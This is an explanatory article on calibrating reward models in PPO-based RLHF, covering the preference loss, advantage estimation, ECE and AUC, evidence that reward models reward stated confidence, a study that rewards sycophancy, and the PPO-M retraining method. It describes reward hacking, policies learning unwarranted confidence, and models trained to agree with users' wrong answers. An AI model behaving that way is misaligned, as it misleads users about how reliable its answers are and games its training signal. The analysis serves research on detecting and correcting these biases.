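# Calibrating reward models and reward scores in PPO training, and the effect on open-ended generation

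## How a reward score enters PPO and what it means to calibrate it

Reward calibration means correcting systematic errors in the scores used to train a language model. These errors arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person or another model marks one response in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers use these pairs to train a separate network, the reward model, to score any response with a single number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher. Early systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this stage.

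The score only approximates what people want, and training on it magnifies its faults. If long answers earn an undeserved half point, the policy drifts towards long answers. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while the quality of the responses stays the same or falls. The danger is greatest in open-ended generation (conversation, advice, stories and other text with no single correct answer) because the score is often the only training signal there. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes two remedies for one such fault, overstated confidence. PPO-M retrains the reward model, and PPO-C adjusts the score during training.

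### What the preference loss fixes

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard training objective from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. The model gives each response a hidden strength, written as e raised to its score R. The probability that a judge picks the chosen response is its share of the two strengths:

P = e^R(chosen) / (e^R(chosen) + e^R(rejected))

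Dividing top and bottom by e^R(chosen) turns this into σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid, a curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If those scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

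If the scores 2 and 1 become 102 and 101, the difference is still 1, so the loss is still 0.31. Adding any amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt x also leaves the loss unchanged, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and f(x) cancels in the subtraction. No term in the loss compares responses to different prompts. A reward model may score a poem at 4 and a tax answer at 1, but nothing in its training data supports the conclusion that the poem is better. The network's starting weights and how it generalises determine the offset between the two prompts.

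In theory, this freedom matters very little. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) groups reward functions into classes. Members of a class differ only by some function of the prompt, f(x), as *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates the definition. They all imply the same preferences. They also share the same best policy when training maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, because f(x) adds the same amount whatever the policy writes. A related consequence, drawn in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), is that a family of reward functions can reproduce the true preferences exactly without containing the true reward.

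The offset causes two problems. It can destabilize learning, because the algorithm has to learn the typical score for each prompt before it can tell a good response from a bad one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, dealt with part of this by adding a constant to the reward model so that human-written demonstrations had a mean score of 0 before reinforcement learning began. Because the same constant applies to the whole dataset, the differences between prompts remain. The offset also affects any correction that compares a score with scores from other prompts, as PPO-C does with its running average. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens a single score scale across domains to one rating system for chess, Go and poker. One possible fix is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts.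 *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) supports such comparisons for a different reason. It argues that they improve annotation quality in expectation, because the two items tend to differ more.

### One response through PPO

PPO for language models uses four networks: the policy, the reward model, the reference model (a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, usually the SFT model) and the critic, which predicts future reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao et al., 2025) describes every step from reward score to update.

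The policy writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The reward model gives the finished response a single score, which PPO assigns to the last token. PPO also subtracts a penalty from every token's reward, including the last, for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is a coefficient η times the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The return at a token is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end. The critic learns by regression to predict the return, and in the simplest case the advantage is the return minus this prediction.

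The table follows an invented four-token response with a score of 1.5 and η = 0.1.

| Token | Log-ratio to reference | Reward at this token | Return | Critic's prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.42 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 1.42 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.27 |

All four advantages are positive, so the response did better than the critic predicted and the update makes each of its tokens more likely. Most implementations use a smoother estimate called generalised advantage estimation. It computes the critic's error at each step, r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t), where r is the reward at a token, V is the critic's prediction and γ is a discount on later rewards. It then adds up the errors from each token onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step. A lower λ reduces noise but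 relies more on the critic. When γ and λ are both 1, the sum reduces to the subtraction in the table. Lambert reports that RLHF for language models sets γ to 1 in practice, because the score applies to the whole response.

In the last step, the clipped update, PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability under the policy that wrote the response. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. For example, if ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10, a positive advantage stops pushing the probability up once it passes 0.12, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once it falls below 0.08. This limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy, but later batches can keep pushing it in the same direction, so PPO also needs the KL penalty to restrain total drift from the reference model.

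The two possible errors in a score affect the update very differently. If every score for the prompt in the table rises by 2, the advantages jump to between 2.27 and 2.52 until the critic's predictions have also risen by 2. Until then, the update pushes up the probability of every response to that prompt, good or bad. Since probabilities must sum to 1, these pushes cancel on average, but they add noise to the update.

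An error that depends on the response does not cancel out of the advantage. For example, a reward model might add one undeserved point whenever an answer ends on a confident line. If the policy writes such a line half the time, an accurate critic predicts an average bonus of half a point. The error then adds 0.5 to the advantage of confident endings and subtracts 0.5 from that of cautious ones, so the policy learns to end confidently. The added advantage shrinks as confident endings become more common, but the critic's prediction reaches the full point only when the policy has stopped writing cautious endings.

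### Where a correction can enter

Developers can intervene at the reward model, at the score or at the advantage.

Retraining the reward model, as PPO-M does, changes how it ranks responses, including responses unlike any in the training pairs. This requires another round of training and can change rankings that nobody intended to alter.

Adjusting the score means applying a formula to the reward model's output without changing the model. PPO-C does this, as do methods that subtract an estimated effect of length or keep the score within bounds. The formula can use only its inputs, such as the raw score, the stated confidence, the word count or the score of a reference response. Some formulas do not change the ranking of responses. For example, if every response to a prompt uses the same reference response, subtracting the reference's score, which gives a centred reward, and applying an increasing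 function to the result keeps the responses in the same order. This changes only how strongly PPO reacts to the gaps between them.

Corrections at the advantage stage mostly address numerical problems. Lambert describes whitening, which rescales rewards or advantages to zero mean and unit variance, as an aid to stability. Whitening applies the same shift and scale to every value in a batch, so a long answer that outranked a better short one still does afterwards.

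### Four meanings of "calibrated"

The literature uses "calibrated reward" in at least four senses, and a result in one of them says little about the rest.

Leng and colleagues study the calibration of the confidence that the policy states in its responses. They use a confidence prompt, a system prompt that asks for a confidence score from 0 to 10 with the answer, and call the stated score verbalised confidence. The model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it marks "Confidence: 8" are right. Strictly, this is a property of the trained policy, and the reward is calibrated to the extent that it favours high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Leng and colleagues work without an answer key and treat chosen responses as good and rejected ones as bad. This is convenient but imprecise, because a rejected response may be correct and merely worse written. For a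 poem or a letter of condolence, it is also unclear what accuracy the confidence score should match.

A statistician would more naturally define calibration by the reward model's implied probabilities. Through the sigmoid, a score difference of 1 implies a 73% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response, and the model is calibrated if judges do prefer it in about 73% of such pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, tests calibration in this sense. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect this calibration, because the score differences stay the same. Multiplying every score by 3 preserves the ranking of responses but makes a calibrated model overconfident, because the implied probability for a pair that differed by 1 rises from 73% to 95%.

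Many papers instead use "calibration" to mean that the score should not respond to features unrelated to quality, and length is the standard example. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), which describes how developers aligned the ChatGLM models, notes that people tend to prefer longer, well-structured responses and that the reward model may overweight such secondary features at the expense of content. To counter this, they balance the preference data by length before training. This aim can conflict with matching preference probabilities. If annotators pick longer answers 60% of the time at equal quality, a reward model that predicts their choices accurately has a length bias, and removing the bias makes its predictions worse. Whether removing it is better depends on whether the annotators' taste for length is a mistake or a preference, which the comparison data alone cannot show.

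In the remaining, practical sense, calibration means keeping scores on a scale that the learning algorithm can handle. ChatGLM's developers saw the distribution of scores swing widely during reward-model training and added a term similar to a squared penalty to the loss to steady it. Fu and colleagues hypothesize that very large rewards destabilize PPO by increasing the variance of returns. The critic, which learns by squared error, then predicts returns poorly, which makes the advantages erratic and the policy updates too aggressive. Their loss curves show a steadier critic loss when the reward is bounded. Scale also sets the balance between the score and the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty coefficient η, so inflated scores let the policy move further from its starting point.

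### Measuring stated confidence: ECE and AUC

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how closely confidence matches accuracy, with lower values indicating a closer match. To compute it, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

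Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 42 are correct, and 40 answers at confidence 0.5, of which 20 are correct. Accuracy is 0.70 in the 0.9 bin, a gap of 0.20, and 0.50 in the 0.5 bin, a gap of 0. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

The model got 62 of the 100 questions right. If its confidence had been 0.62 on every question, all the answers would fall in one bin, with confidence 0.62 and accuracy 0.62. The ECE would be 0, the best possible score, even though the confidence would no longer help a user tell a right answer from a wrong one.

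AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, detects this failure. It is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Of the 62 × 38 = 2,356 such pairs in the example, the correct answer has higher confidence in 840 and ties in 1,156, which gives an AUC of about 0.60. If every answer had a stated confidence of 0.62, every pair would tie and the AUC would be 0.5, the level of chance. A model can therefore have a low ECE even when its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. AUC does not measure whether confidence matches accuracy, so a model that states 0.2 on all its correct answers and 0.1 on all its wrong ones has an AUC of 1 despite a very poor ECE.

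Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on accuracy, so ECE figures for two models are hard to compare unless their accuracies are close. Leng and colleagues report baseline figures for their Llama3-8B SFT model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The model got 12% right with an ECE of 0.86 when it answered directly, and 55% right with an ECE of 0.44 when it reasoned step by step first. In both cases accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.98, as they would if the model gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%. This suggests that ECE improved because the model got more answers right, not because it became less confident. The AUC stayed close to chance, at 0.52 and 0.51.

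### Benchmarks for open conversation

ECE and AUC require questions with known answers. To evaluate free text, studies of reward calibration mostly use three benchmarks in which a strong language model judges the responses.

MT-Bench consists of 80 multi-turn questions across several kinds of task. The judge scores each reply out of 10, and papers report the average, sometimes with separate figures for the first and second turns. With so few questions, small differences in the average are unreliable.

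Arena-Hard contains 500 queries, mostly about technical problem-solving. The judge compares each response with a fixed baseline model's response, and the score reflects how often the tested model wins. Leng and colleagues say Arena-Hard agrees more closely with human rankings than MT-Bench does. Its focus on technical problems makes it a weak test of how well a model writes stories or gives personal advice.

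AlpacaEval also reports a win rate against a baseline, on single-turn instructions. Because judges tend to favour longer replies, version 2.0 adds a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote replies of similar length. The baseline varies between papers. Fu and colleagues use their own SFT model, which scores 50% by definition, and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, so their percentages are not comparable with published leaderboards.

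All three measure whether a judge likes a response, not whether the confidence expressed in it is warranted. The judge may also share the reward model's weaknesses. The standard MT-Bench comparison prompt, which Lambert reprints, includes an instruction not to let the length or order of the responses influence the decision, but the effect of this instruction has to be tested.

### PPO and GRPO

According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, many initial efforts after ChatGPT built on PPO, and simpler methods without a critic became more popular later. The best known of these is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work and used again for its R1 reasoning model. Lambert calls GRPO particularly popular for reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the final answer. PPO remains a standard choice where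 the score comes from a model of human preferences. Fu and colleagues describe it as widely adopted in RLHF, and *RewardUQ* lists both PPO and GRPO as algorithms that may use a reward model's scores. Published work gives at best a partial picture of what large companies use, because much of their research is private.

GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison within a group of responses. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, and the drift penalty usually goes into the loss rather than the reward. Dropping the critic avoids the memory use and difficulty of training another large network.

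GRPO's normalization of rewards within a group changes which calibration errors matter. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give advantages of roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and so do scores of 101, 102, 103 and 104, so a constant added to every score for a prompt has no effect and no critic has to learn it. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 also give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore removes most problems of scale, but it magnifies differences that may be pure noise; a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. A bias towards long or confident responses remains, because it raises some scores in the group above others. Fu and colleagues found that bounding the reward helped less under GRPO than under PPO, which supports their view that much of the benefit of bounding comes from a steadier critic.

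## The finding that reward models favour stated confidence

Leng and colleagues designed PPO-M and PPO-C after two preliminary experiments. In the first, language models stated higher confidence after preference training than before it. In the second, reward models gave a response a higher score when it ended with a high confidence rating, even if the response was poor. Leng and colleagues suggest that this scoring bias explains the rise in stated confidence.

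### Confidence before and after preference training

The before-and-after comparison used two pairs of publicly available models. The first was a Llama3-8B SFT model and its PPO-trained counterpart, and the second was Tulu-2-7B and Tulu-2-DPO-7B. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind Tulu-2-DPO-7B, trains a language model directly on chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

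Each model answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence in each answer. The ratings covered a wide range before preference training, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards, under both PPO and DPO. Leng and colleagues found the same pattern on five other datasets: grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), science exam questions (SciQ), questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), an object-counting task, and professional exam questions in accounting, law, medicine and teaching.

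If training makes a model more accurate, its confidence should rise too, so the confidence distributions alone cannot show that calibration got worse.

### The RewardBench test

RewardBench is a public benchmark of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Leng and colleagues put the confidence prompt before each question and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each response. They drew high ratings at random from 7 to 10 and low ratings from 0 to 3, so the ratings carried no information about the responses. They counted how often a reward model scored each response in a pair above the other.

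| Comparison | One side | Other side | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | Chosen response, no rating | Rejected response, no rating | Whether the scorer can tell better from worse |
| Reversed confidence | Chosen response, low rating | Rejected response, high rating | Whether a rating can outweigh quality |
| Same chosen response | High rating | Low rating | The effect of the rating on a good response |
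| Same rejected response | High rating | Low rating | The effect of the rating on a worse response |

The main test covered ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a conventional reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which can also score responses because DPO training defines an implicit reward. Both usually scored the chosen response above the rejected one in the original pairs. The rejected response scored higher far more often when it carried a high confidence rating and the chosen response carried a low one. When the two sides were identical apart from the rating, both models consistently gave the higher score to the version with the high rating, whether the response was originally chosen or rejected.

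The comparison on rejected responses is the most informative because the reward models favoured high confidence ratings there too. A calibrated reward model would favour high ratings on chosen responses and low ratings on rejected ones, while one unaffected by ratings would favour each about equally often.

Leng and colleagues also tested other reward models, and all showed the bias to varying degrees. To check whether the confidence prompt was responsible, they removed it and left only the ratings. The bias weakened but did not disappear. The prompt may strengthen the bias because it defines the rating as certainty that the answer is "accurate or helpful". A reward model that has seen this definition may treat "Confidence: 2" as a sign that the answer is bad. This inference is poorly supported because the ratings are barely informative. When the Llama3-8B SFT model answered directly, its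 ratings had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.61 on the six datasets.

The test counts wins but does not measure the size of the score gaps, which affects PPO training. A reward model that always favours the high rating by 0.01 points would look worse in this test than one that favours it by two points in 80% of pairs, yet it would do far less damage in training. The test also never compares a rated response with the same response without a rating, so the results cannot distinguish a bonus for high confidence from a penalty for low confidence.

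### Earlier evidence from wording

Slightly older evidence points towards a penalty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied confidence expressed in words. They call phrases such as "I'm certain it's" strengtheners and phrases such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" weakeners. A plain statement, such as "It's Nouakchott", contains neither.

A reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, scored 183 pairs of questions and responses built from 30 common phrasings. Every question asked for the capital of a country, and each response was an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain statements received an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

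In a separate experiment, 25 people saw similar openings and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements 86% of the time, on strengtheners 89% and on weakeners 10%. People thus treated a plain statement almost like an expression of certainty, but the reward model scored the two 3.2 points apart, a wider gap than the 2.7 points between strengtheners and weakeners. Training on these scores would discourage a policy from mentioning its confidence at all, and its answers would still sound confident to readers.

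Zhou and colleagues then searched four preference datasets used to train the reward model for the source of the bias. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters picked texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain texts. They picked plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty.

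These counts do not control for quality. A hedged answer may have lost because its writer did not know the answer, in which case the rater was right to reject it. The raters' preferences were also mild. A 9% difference means a split of at most about 55 to 45, whereas a reward gap of 3.2, passed through the sigmoid, implies a 96% chance that a judge prefers the plain statement. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the datasets contain full responses and the reward test used short fragments. Still, they suggest that a reward model can turn a slight preference in its training data into a large difference in score.

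Zhou and colleagues also found a before-and-after pattern like the one in the confidence ratings. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base and supervised fine-tuned models produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model produced more strengtheners than weakeners. Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions. Across nine deployed models, 47% of answers containing a strengthener were wrong.

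A short period of overconfidence had lasting effects on users. In a 50-round trivia game, one group of participants saw five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. The system's wording was well calibrated from then on, but this group made the right decision in only 86% of the later rounds. A group that saw five hedged correct answers instead recovered to 98%.

Later models vary more. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) examined five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some models, strengtheners and weakeners matched the correctness of the answers perfectly, while in others the relationship was reversed. Ulmer and colleagues list alignment for helpfulness among several sources of bias, including training data and the context of the conversation. However, a 2026 study of five newer reward models, covered later with methods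 for removing such biases, still found a penalty on hedging.

### From a biased score to an overconfident policy

Finding both a biased reward model and an overconfident policy does not prove that the bias caused the overconfidence. A reward model's preference for high ratings can affect PPO only if the sampled responses contain ratings that differ. Leng and colleagues' standard PPO run used 20,480 prompts without the confidence prompt, so the policy was unlikely to write ratings for the bias to act on. If training of this kind raises stated confidence, much of the effect must arise in some other way. For example, a penalty on hedged wording might carry over to numerical ratings, but the experiments do not test this.

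The Tulu-2 result adds less than it seems to, because the same model appears as both the biased scorer and the overconfident language model. A DPO model's implicit reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the trained model's probability, π_ref is the reference model's and β is a constant. When two responses differ only in their final rating, everything before the rating cancels. The response rated 9 then scores higher than the same response rated 2 exactly when

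π(9) / π(2) > π_ref(9) / π_ref(2).

In other words, training has made the model more likely to write 9 rather than 2 after that response. This is nearly the same as the rise in stated confidence, measured differently, so it cannot explain that rise.

A control run by Leng and colleagues is a better test. It kept the uncorrected reward model but added the confidence prompt to 25% of the single-turn training prompts, so that the bias had confidence ratings to act on. The table compares this run with the SFT model and standard PPO for Llama3-8B, using direct answers. The last three columns show accuracy plus ECE. This sum equals the model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level; otherwise it is an upper limit on that average.

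| Dataset | ECE, SFT | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO with confidence prompts | Sum, SFT | Sum, PPO | Sum, PPO with confidence prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
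| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Leng and colleagues say that standard PPO makes calibration worse. This fits their results for Mistral-7B better than those for Llama3-8B, the other model family in the study. ECE rose on five of the six datasets for Mistral-7B, but fell on four of the six for Llama3-8B with direct answers. The fall may be because accuracy rose on those four datasets by more than stated confidence did, which probably rose by less than two percentage points on each of the six.

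Adding confidence prompts had a much larger effect on Llama3-8B. The sum reached 0.99 or 1.00 on every dataset, which suggests that the model gave a rating of 10 almost every time, and AUC fell to about chance level (0.50 to 0.52). ECE was higher than under standard PPO on five datasets. It was lower only on object counting, where the drop matches a gain in accuracy.

This control run differs from standard PPO only in its prompts, so it cannot by itself rule out that practice at giving ratings caused the change. The run with the repaired reward model (PPO-M) used the same prompts and had a lower ECE on all six datasets, which suggests that the reward model's scores were the cause. The evidence is weaker for Mistral-7B, where adding confidence prompts raised the sum by at most 1.5 percentage points. Its learning rate was one-fifth as high and its initial drift penalty five times as large,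 which limited how much the policy could change and may explain the difference.

The evidence therefore best supports the causal claim for policies trained with prompts to rate their own confidence. It is much weaker for the overconfidence of models trained without such prompts. A stronger test would be to train the same SFT model with several reward models that differ only in how much they favour high ratings, and check whether stated confidence rises with the bias.

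### A reward designed to encourage false agreement

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, manipulated the reward directly to encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. A response earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 point for disagreeing and earned 0.2 points for doing neither. Words such as "definitely" and "certainly" could add up to 0.5 points. Sahoo compared the trained model with the original Qwen3-8B and a version fine-tuned on correct answers.

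On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the model trained on correct answers and 0.103 for the model trained to agree. These differences could easily be due to chance. If the reward had no effect on ECE, a gap at least as large as the one between the original model and the model trained to agree would arise about 38% of the time.

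Sahoo thinks the results point towards the "collapse" in the title, but the experiment did not observe one. Sahoo also applied matrix scaling, a correction fitted after training that readjusts the probabilities of the four answer options. The sycophantic model then had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.037 for the model trained on correct answers. Sahoo treats this gap as lasting damage from the reward, but the original model, which never received that reward, ended up worse than both, at 0.060.

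The result may be weak partly because the training had little effect on the model. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the user's wrong answer in two of three sampled cases, and GRPO ran for only 750 steps to change that behaviour. Sahoo also measured confidence differently from Leng and colleagues, using the probabilities the model assigned to the options A to D rather than anything the model wrote. A reward for confident words could change how a model talks about its answers while barely changing those probabilities, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the finding about stated confidence. Sahoo estimates that detecting a difference as small as 0.006 would take roughly 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, a stronger training signal, or both.

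## Retraining the reward model on confidence-labelled responses: PPO-M

If a reward model's preference for high confidence ratings makes a policy overconfident, the direct remedy is to train that preference out of the reward model. In PPO-M, Leng and colleagues fine-tune an existing reward model on responses with confidence ratings attached, so that a high rating raises the score of a good response and lowers the score of a bad one. The fine-tuned model then replaces the original in ordinary PPO.

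### Building the training data

The training pairs come from 12 public preference datasets covering general conversation, code, mathematics and safety. Leng and colleagues removed multi-turn conversations, which they considered unsuitable for a confidence rating, and samples longer than 8,192 tokens. Eight of the datasets include a quality score for each response, and from these they kept only pairs with a large gap between the chosen and rejected scores. The minimum gap varied with the dataset's score scale, from 1 point in a mathematics set to 50 in SHP. This filtering left about 2,500 pairs per dataset.

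In the mathematics set, when the score gap was below 1, both responses often reached the same answer by different routes. Without the filter, labelling one of them "bad" would teach the reward model to prefer low confidence on a correct solution. The other four datasets have no scores, so Leng and colleagues drew 2,500 pairs from each at random. About a third of the data was therefore not filtered by quality gap.

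Next, they put the confidence prompt before each question and made four versions of every pair:

- the chosen response with a high rating
- the chosen response with a low rating
- the rejected response with a high rating
- the rejected response with a low rating

The ratings are random whole numbers in the same format as in the RewardBench test, where high ratings were 7 to 10 and low ratings were 0 to 3. Roughly 30,000 pairs yield about 120,000 rated responses. Fine-tuning takes one pass through the data for the Llama3-8B reward model and two for the Mistral-7B one.

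### The two-term loss

Write x for the prompt with the confidence prompt added, and R for the reward model's score. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(R(x, chosen + high) − R(x, chosen + low)) − log σ(R(x, rejected + low) − R(x, rejected + high)).

Each term is the ordinary preference loss applied to two copies of one response that differ only in their confidence rating. The first term falls as the chosen response's reward with a high rating increases relative to its reward with a low one, and the second falls as the opposite happens for the rejected response.

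If a biased reward model adds one point for a high confidence rating whatever the response, the first term of the loss is 0.31 and the second is 1.31, for a total of 1.63 after rounding. If the model ignored ratings, both terms would be 0.69 and the total would be 1.39. To get below 1.39, the model has to distinguish good responses from bad ones and make the effect of the rating depend on which it is scoring. If a high rating raises the good response's score by one point and lowers the bad response's score by one point, relative to a low rating, the total is 0.63.

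Neither term compares the chosen response with the rejected one. Any part of the reward that depends on the prompt and the response, but not on the confidence rating, cancels out of both subtractions. Like the ordinary preference loss, this loss doesn't constrain the offset between prompts, but it also doesn't constrain the offset between responses to the same prompt. A reward model trained on it from scratch could rank a rejected response far above a chosen one without increasing the loss. PPO-M therefore starts from a reward model that already ranks responses well and relies on brief fine-tuning to leave that ranking intact.

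### A threshold instead of a probability

Leng and colleagues do not derive what their loss converges to, but the answer follows from the formula. Take a response that would be the chosen one in a fraction p of comparisons, as far as the reward model can tell from reading it. Let g be the score with a high rating minus the score with a low rating. The response contributes the first term with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is

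−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g).

The slope of this expression with respect to g is σ(g) − p. It is zero when σ(g) = p, which gives the best gap:

g = log(p / (1 − p)).

A response with p = 0.95 should gain 2.94 points from a high confidence rating, one with p = 0.6 should gain 0.41, one with p = 0.5 should gain nothing, and one with p = 0.2 should lose 1.39. Passing this change in score through the sigmoid returns p, so the ideal reward model contains a calibrated probability.

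If a policy states a high rating with probability q, its expected score under this reward is R(low) + qg. This is linear in q, so the best choice is q = 1 whenever g is positive. A policy that maximises the reward should therefore state high confidence when p is above one half and low confidence when it is below, and treat p = 0.6 exactly like p = 0.95. A squared-error reward, like the Brier-type one in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), makes the true probability the best rating, but it requires known answers.

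The loss also doesn't train the reward model to distinguish between ratings within the same band. Every comparison pairs a rating from 7 to 10 with one from 0 to 3, and the best gap between their scores is the same for every pair, so the ideal reward model must score 7 and 10 equally. Ratings of 4, 5 and 6 never appear in the training data, so their scores depend entirely on how the network generalises. A well-calibrated model would need these middle ratings for questions it gets right about half the time.

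The penalty for drifting from the reference model softens the threshold, though only slightly at the settings Leng and colleagues used. For a fixed response, the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty has

q / (1 − q) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/η),

where q₀ is the reference model's probability of a high rating and η is the penalty coefficient. If η were 1 and q₀ were one half, q would equal p. But Leng and colleagues set the initial coefficient to 0.01 for Llama3-8B, which raises the odds to the power of 100. Starting from an even split, a response with p = 0.51 would then receive a high rating 98% of the time. For Mistral-7B the initial coefficient was 0.05, and the figure is 69%, rising above 99.9% at p = 0.6. Even with η = 1, the policy would give a response with p = 0.7 a high rating in 70% of samples and a low one in the rest. A user who saw one sample would not see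 a 7.

A second limit on the ratings is that p is the chance that a response beats an alternative, not the chance that it is correct. If both answers to a medical question are wrong but one is clearer, the clearer one is the chosen response and the loss ties it to high confidence. Each pair also has one chosen and one rejected response, so p averages one half across the training data whether the responses are mostly excellent or mostly wrong. A policy that answers 90% of questions correctly would therefore have its confidence scored against the same standard as one that answers 10% correctly.

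### Preferences before and after the repair

Leng and colleagues repeated the RewardBench test on the Llama3-8B reward model. The percentages below follow from their counts, with ties left out.

| Comparison | Which version scored higher | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | Chosen response | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Reversed confidence | Chosen response with low rating | 48.3% | 69.1% |
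| Same chosen response | High rating | 97.5% | 64.2% |
| Same rejected response | Low rating | 6.0% | 62.2% |

Retraining barely changed the ranking of unrated responses, so the freedom in the loss did no visible harm there. Before retraining, the reward model favoured the high confidence rating almost regardless of the response. Afterwards, it favoured the high rating in 51% of all same-response comparisons, close to the half expected from the training data.

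Retraining was only moderately successful at linking confidence ratings to quality, which is harder than removing a bias. Across chosen and rejected responses together, the retrained model favoured the appropriate rating 63% of the time, while a model that ignored the ratings would do so 50% of the time. On 36% of chosen responses, it gave the higher score to the version with low confidence, compared with under 3% before retraining. The retrained Mistral-7B reward model behaved similarly, with a weaker preference for high ratings on chosen responses and a preference for low ratings on rejected ones.

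### The experiment

Leng and colleagues tested PPO-M and PPO-C with the same set-up, starting from public SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used a matching public reward model for Llama3-8B and trained one for Mistral-7B on about 80,000 preference pairs. Each PPO run went through the same 20,480 prompts once, in 40 rounds of 512. In every run except plain PPO, 25% of the single-turn prompts included the confidence prompt.

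Four kinds of model serve as comparisons for each family:

- the SFT model
- plain PPO, with the original reward model and no confidence prompts
- the control run that the paper labels PPO†, with the original reward model and the confidence prompts
- PPO-M, with the repaired reward model and the same confidence prompts as the control

Comparing PPO-M with the control is the best way to judge the effect of retraining the reward model, because the two differ only in their reward models. For a developer deciding whether to adopt the whole procedure, the comparison with plain PPO is more useful.

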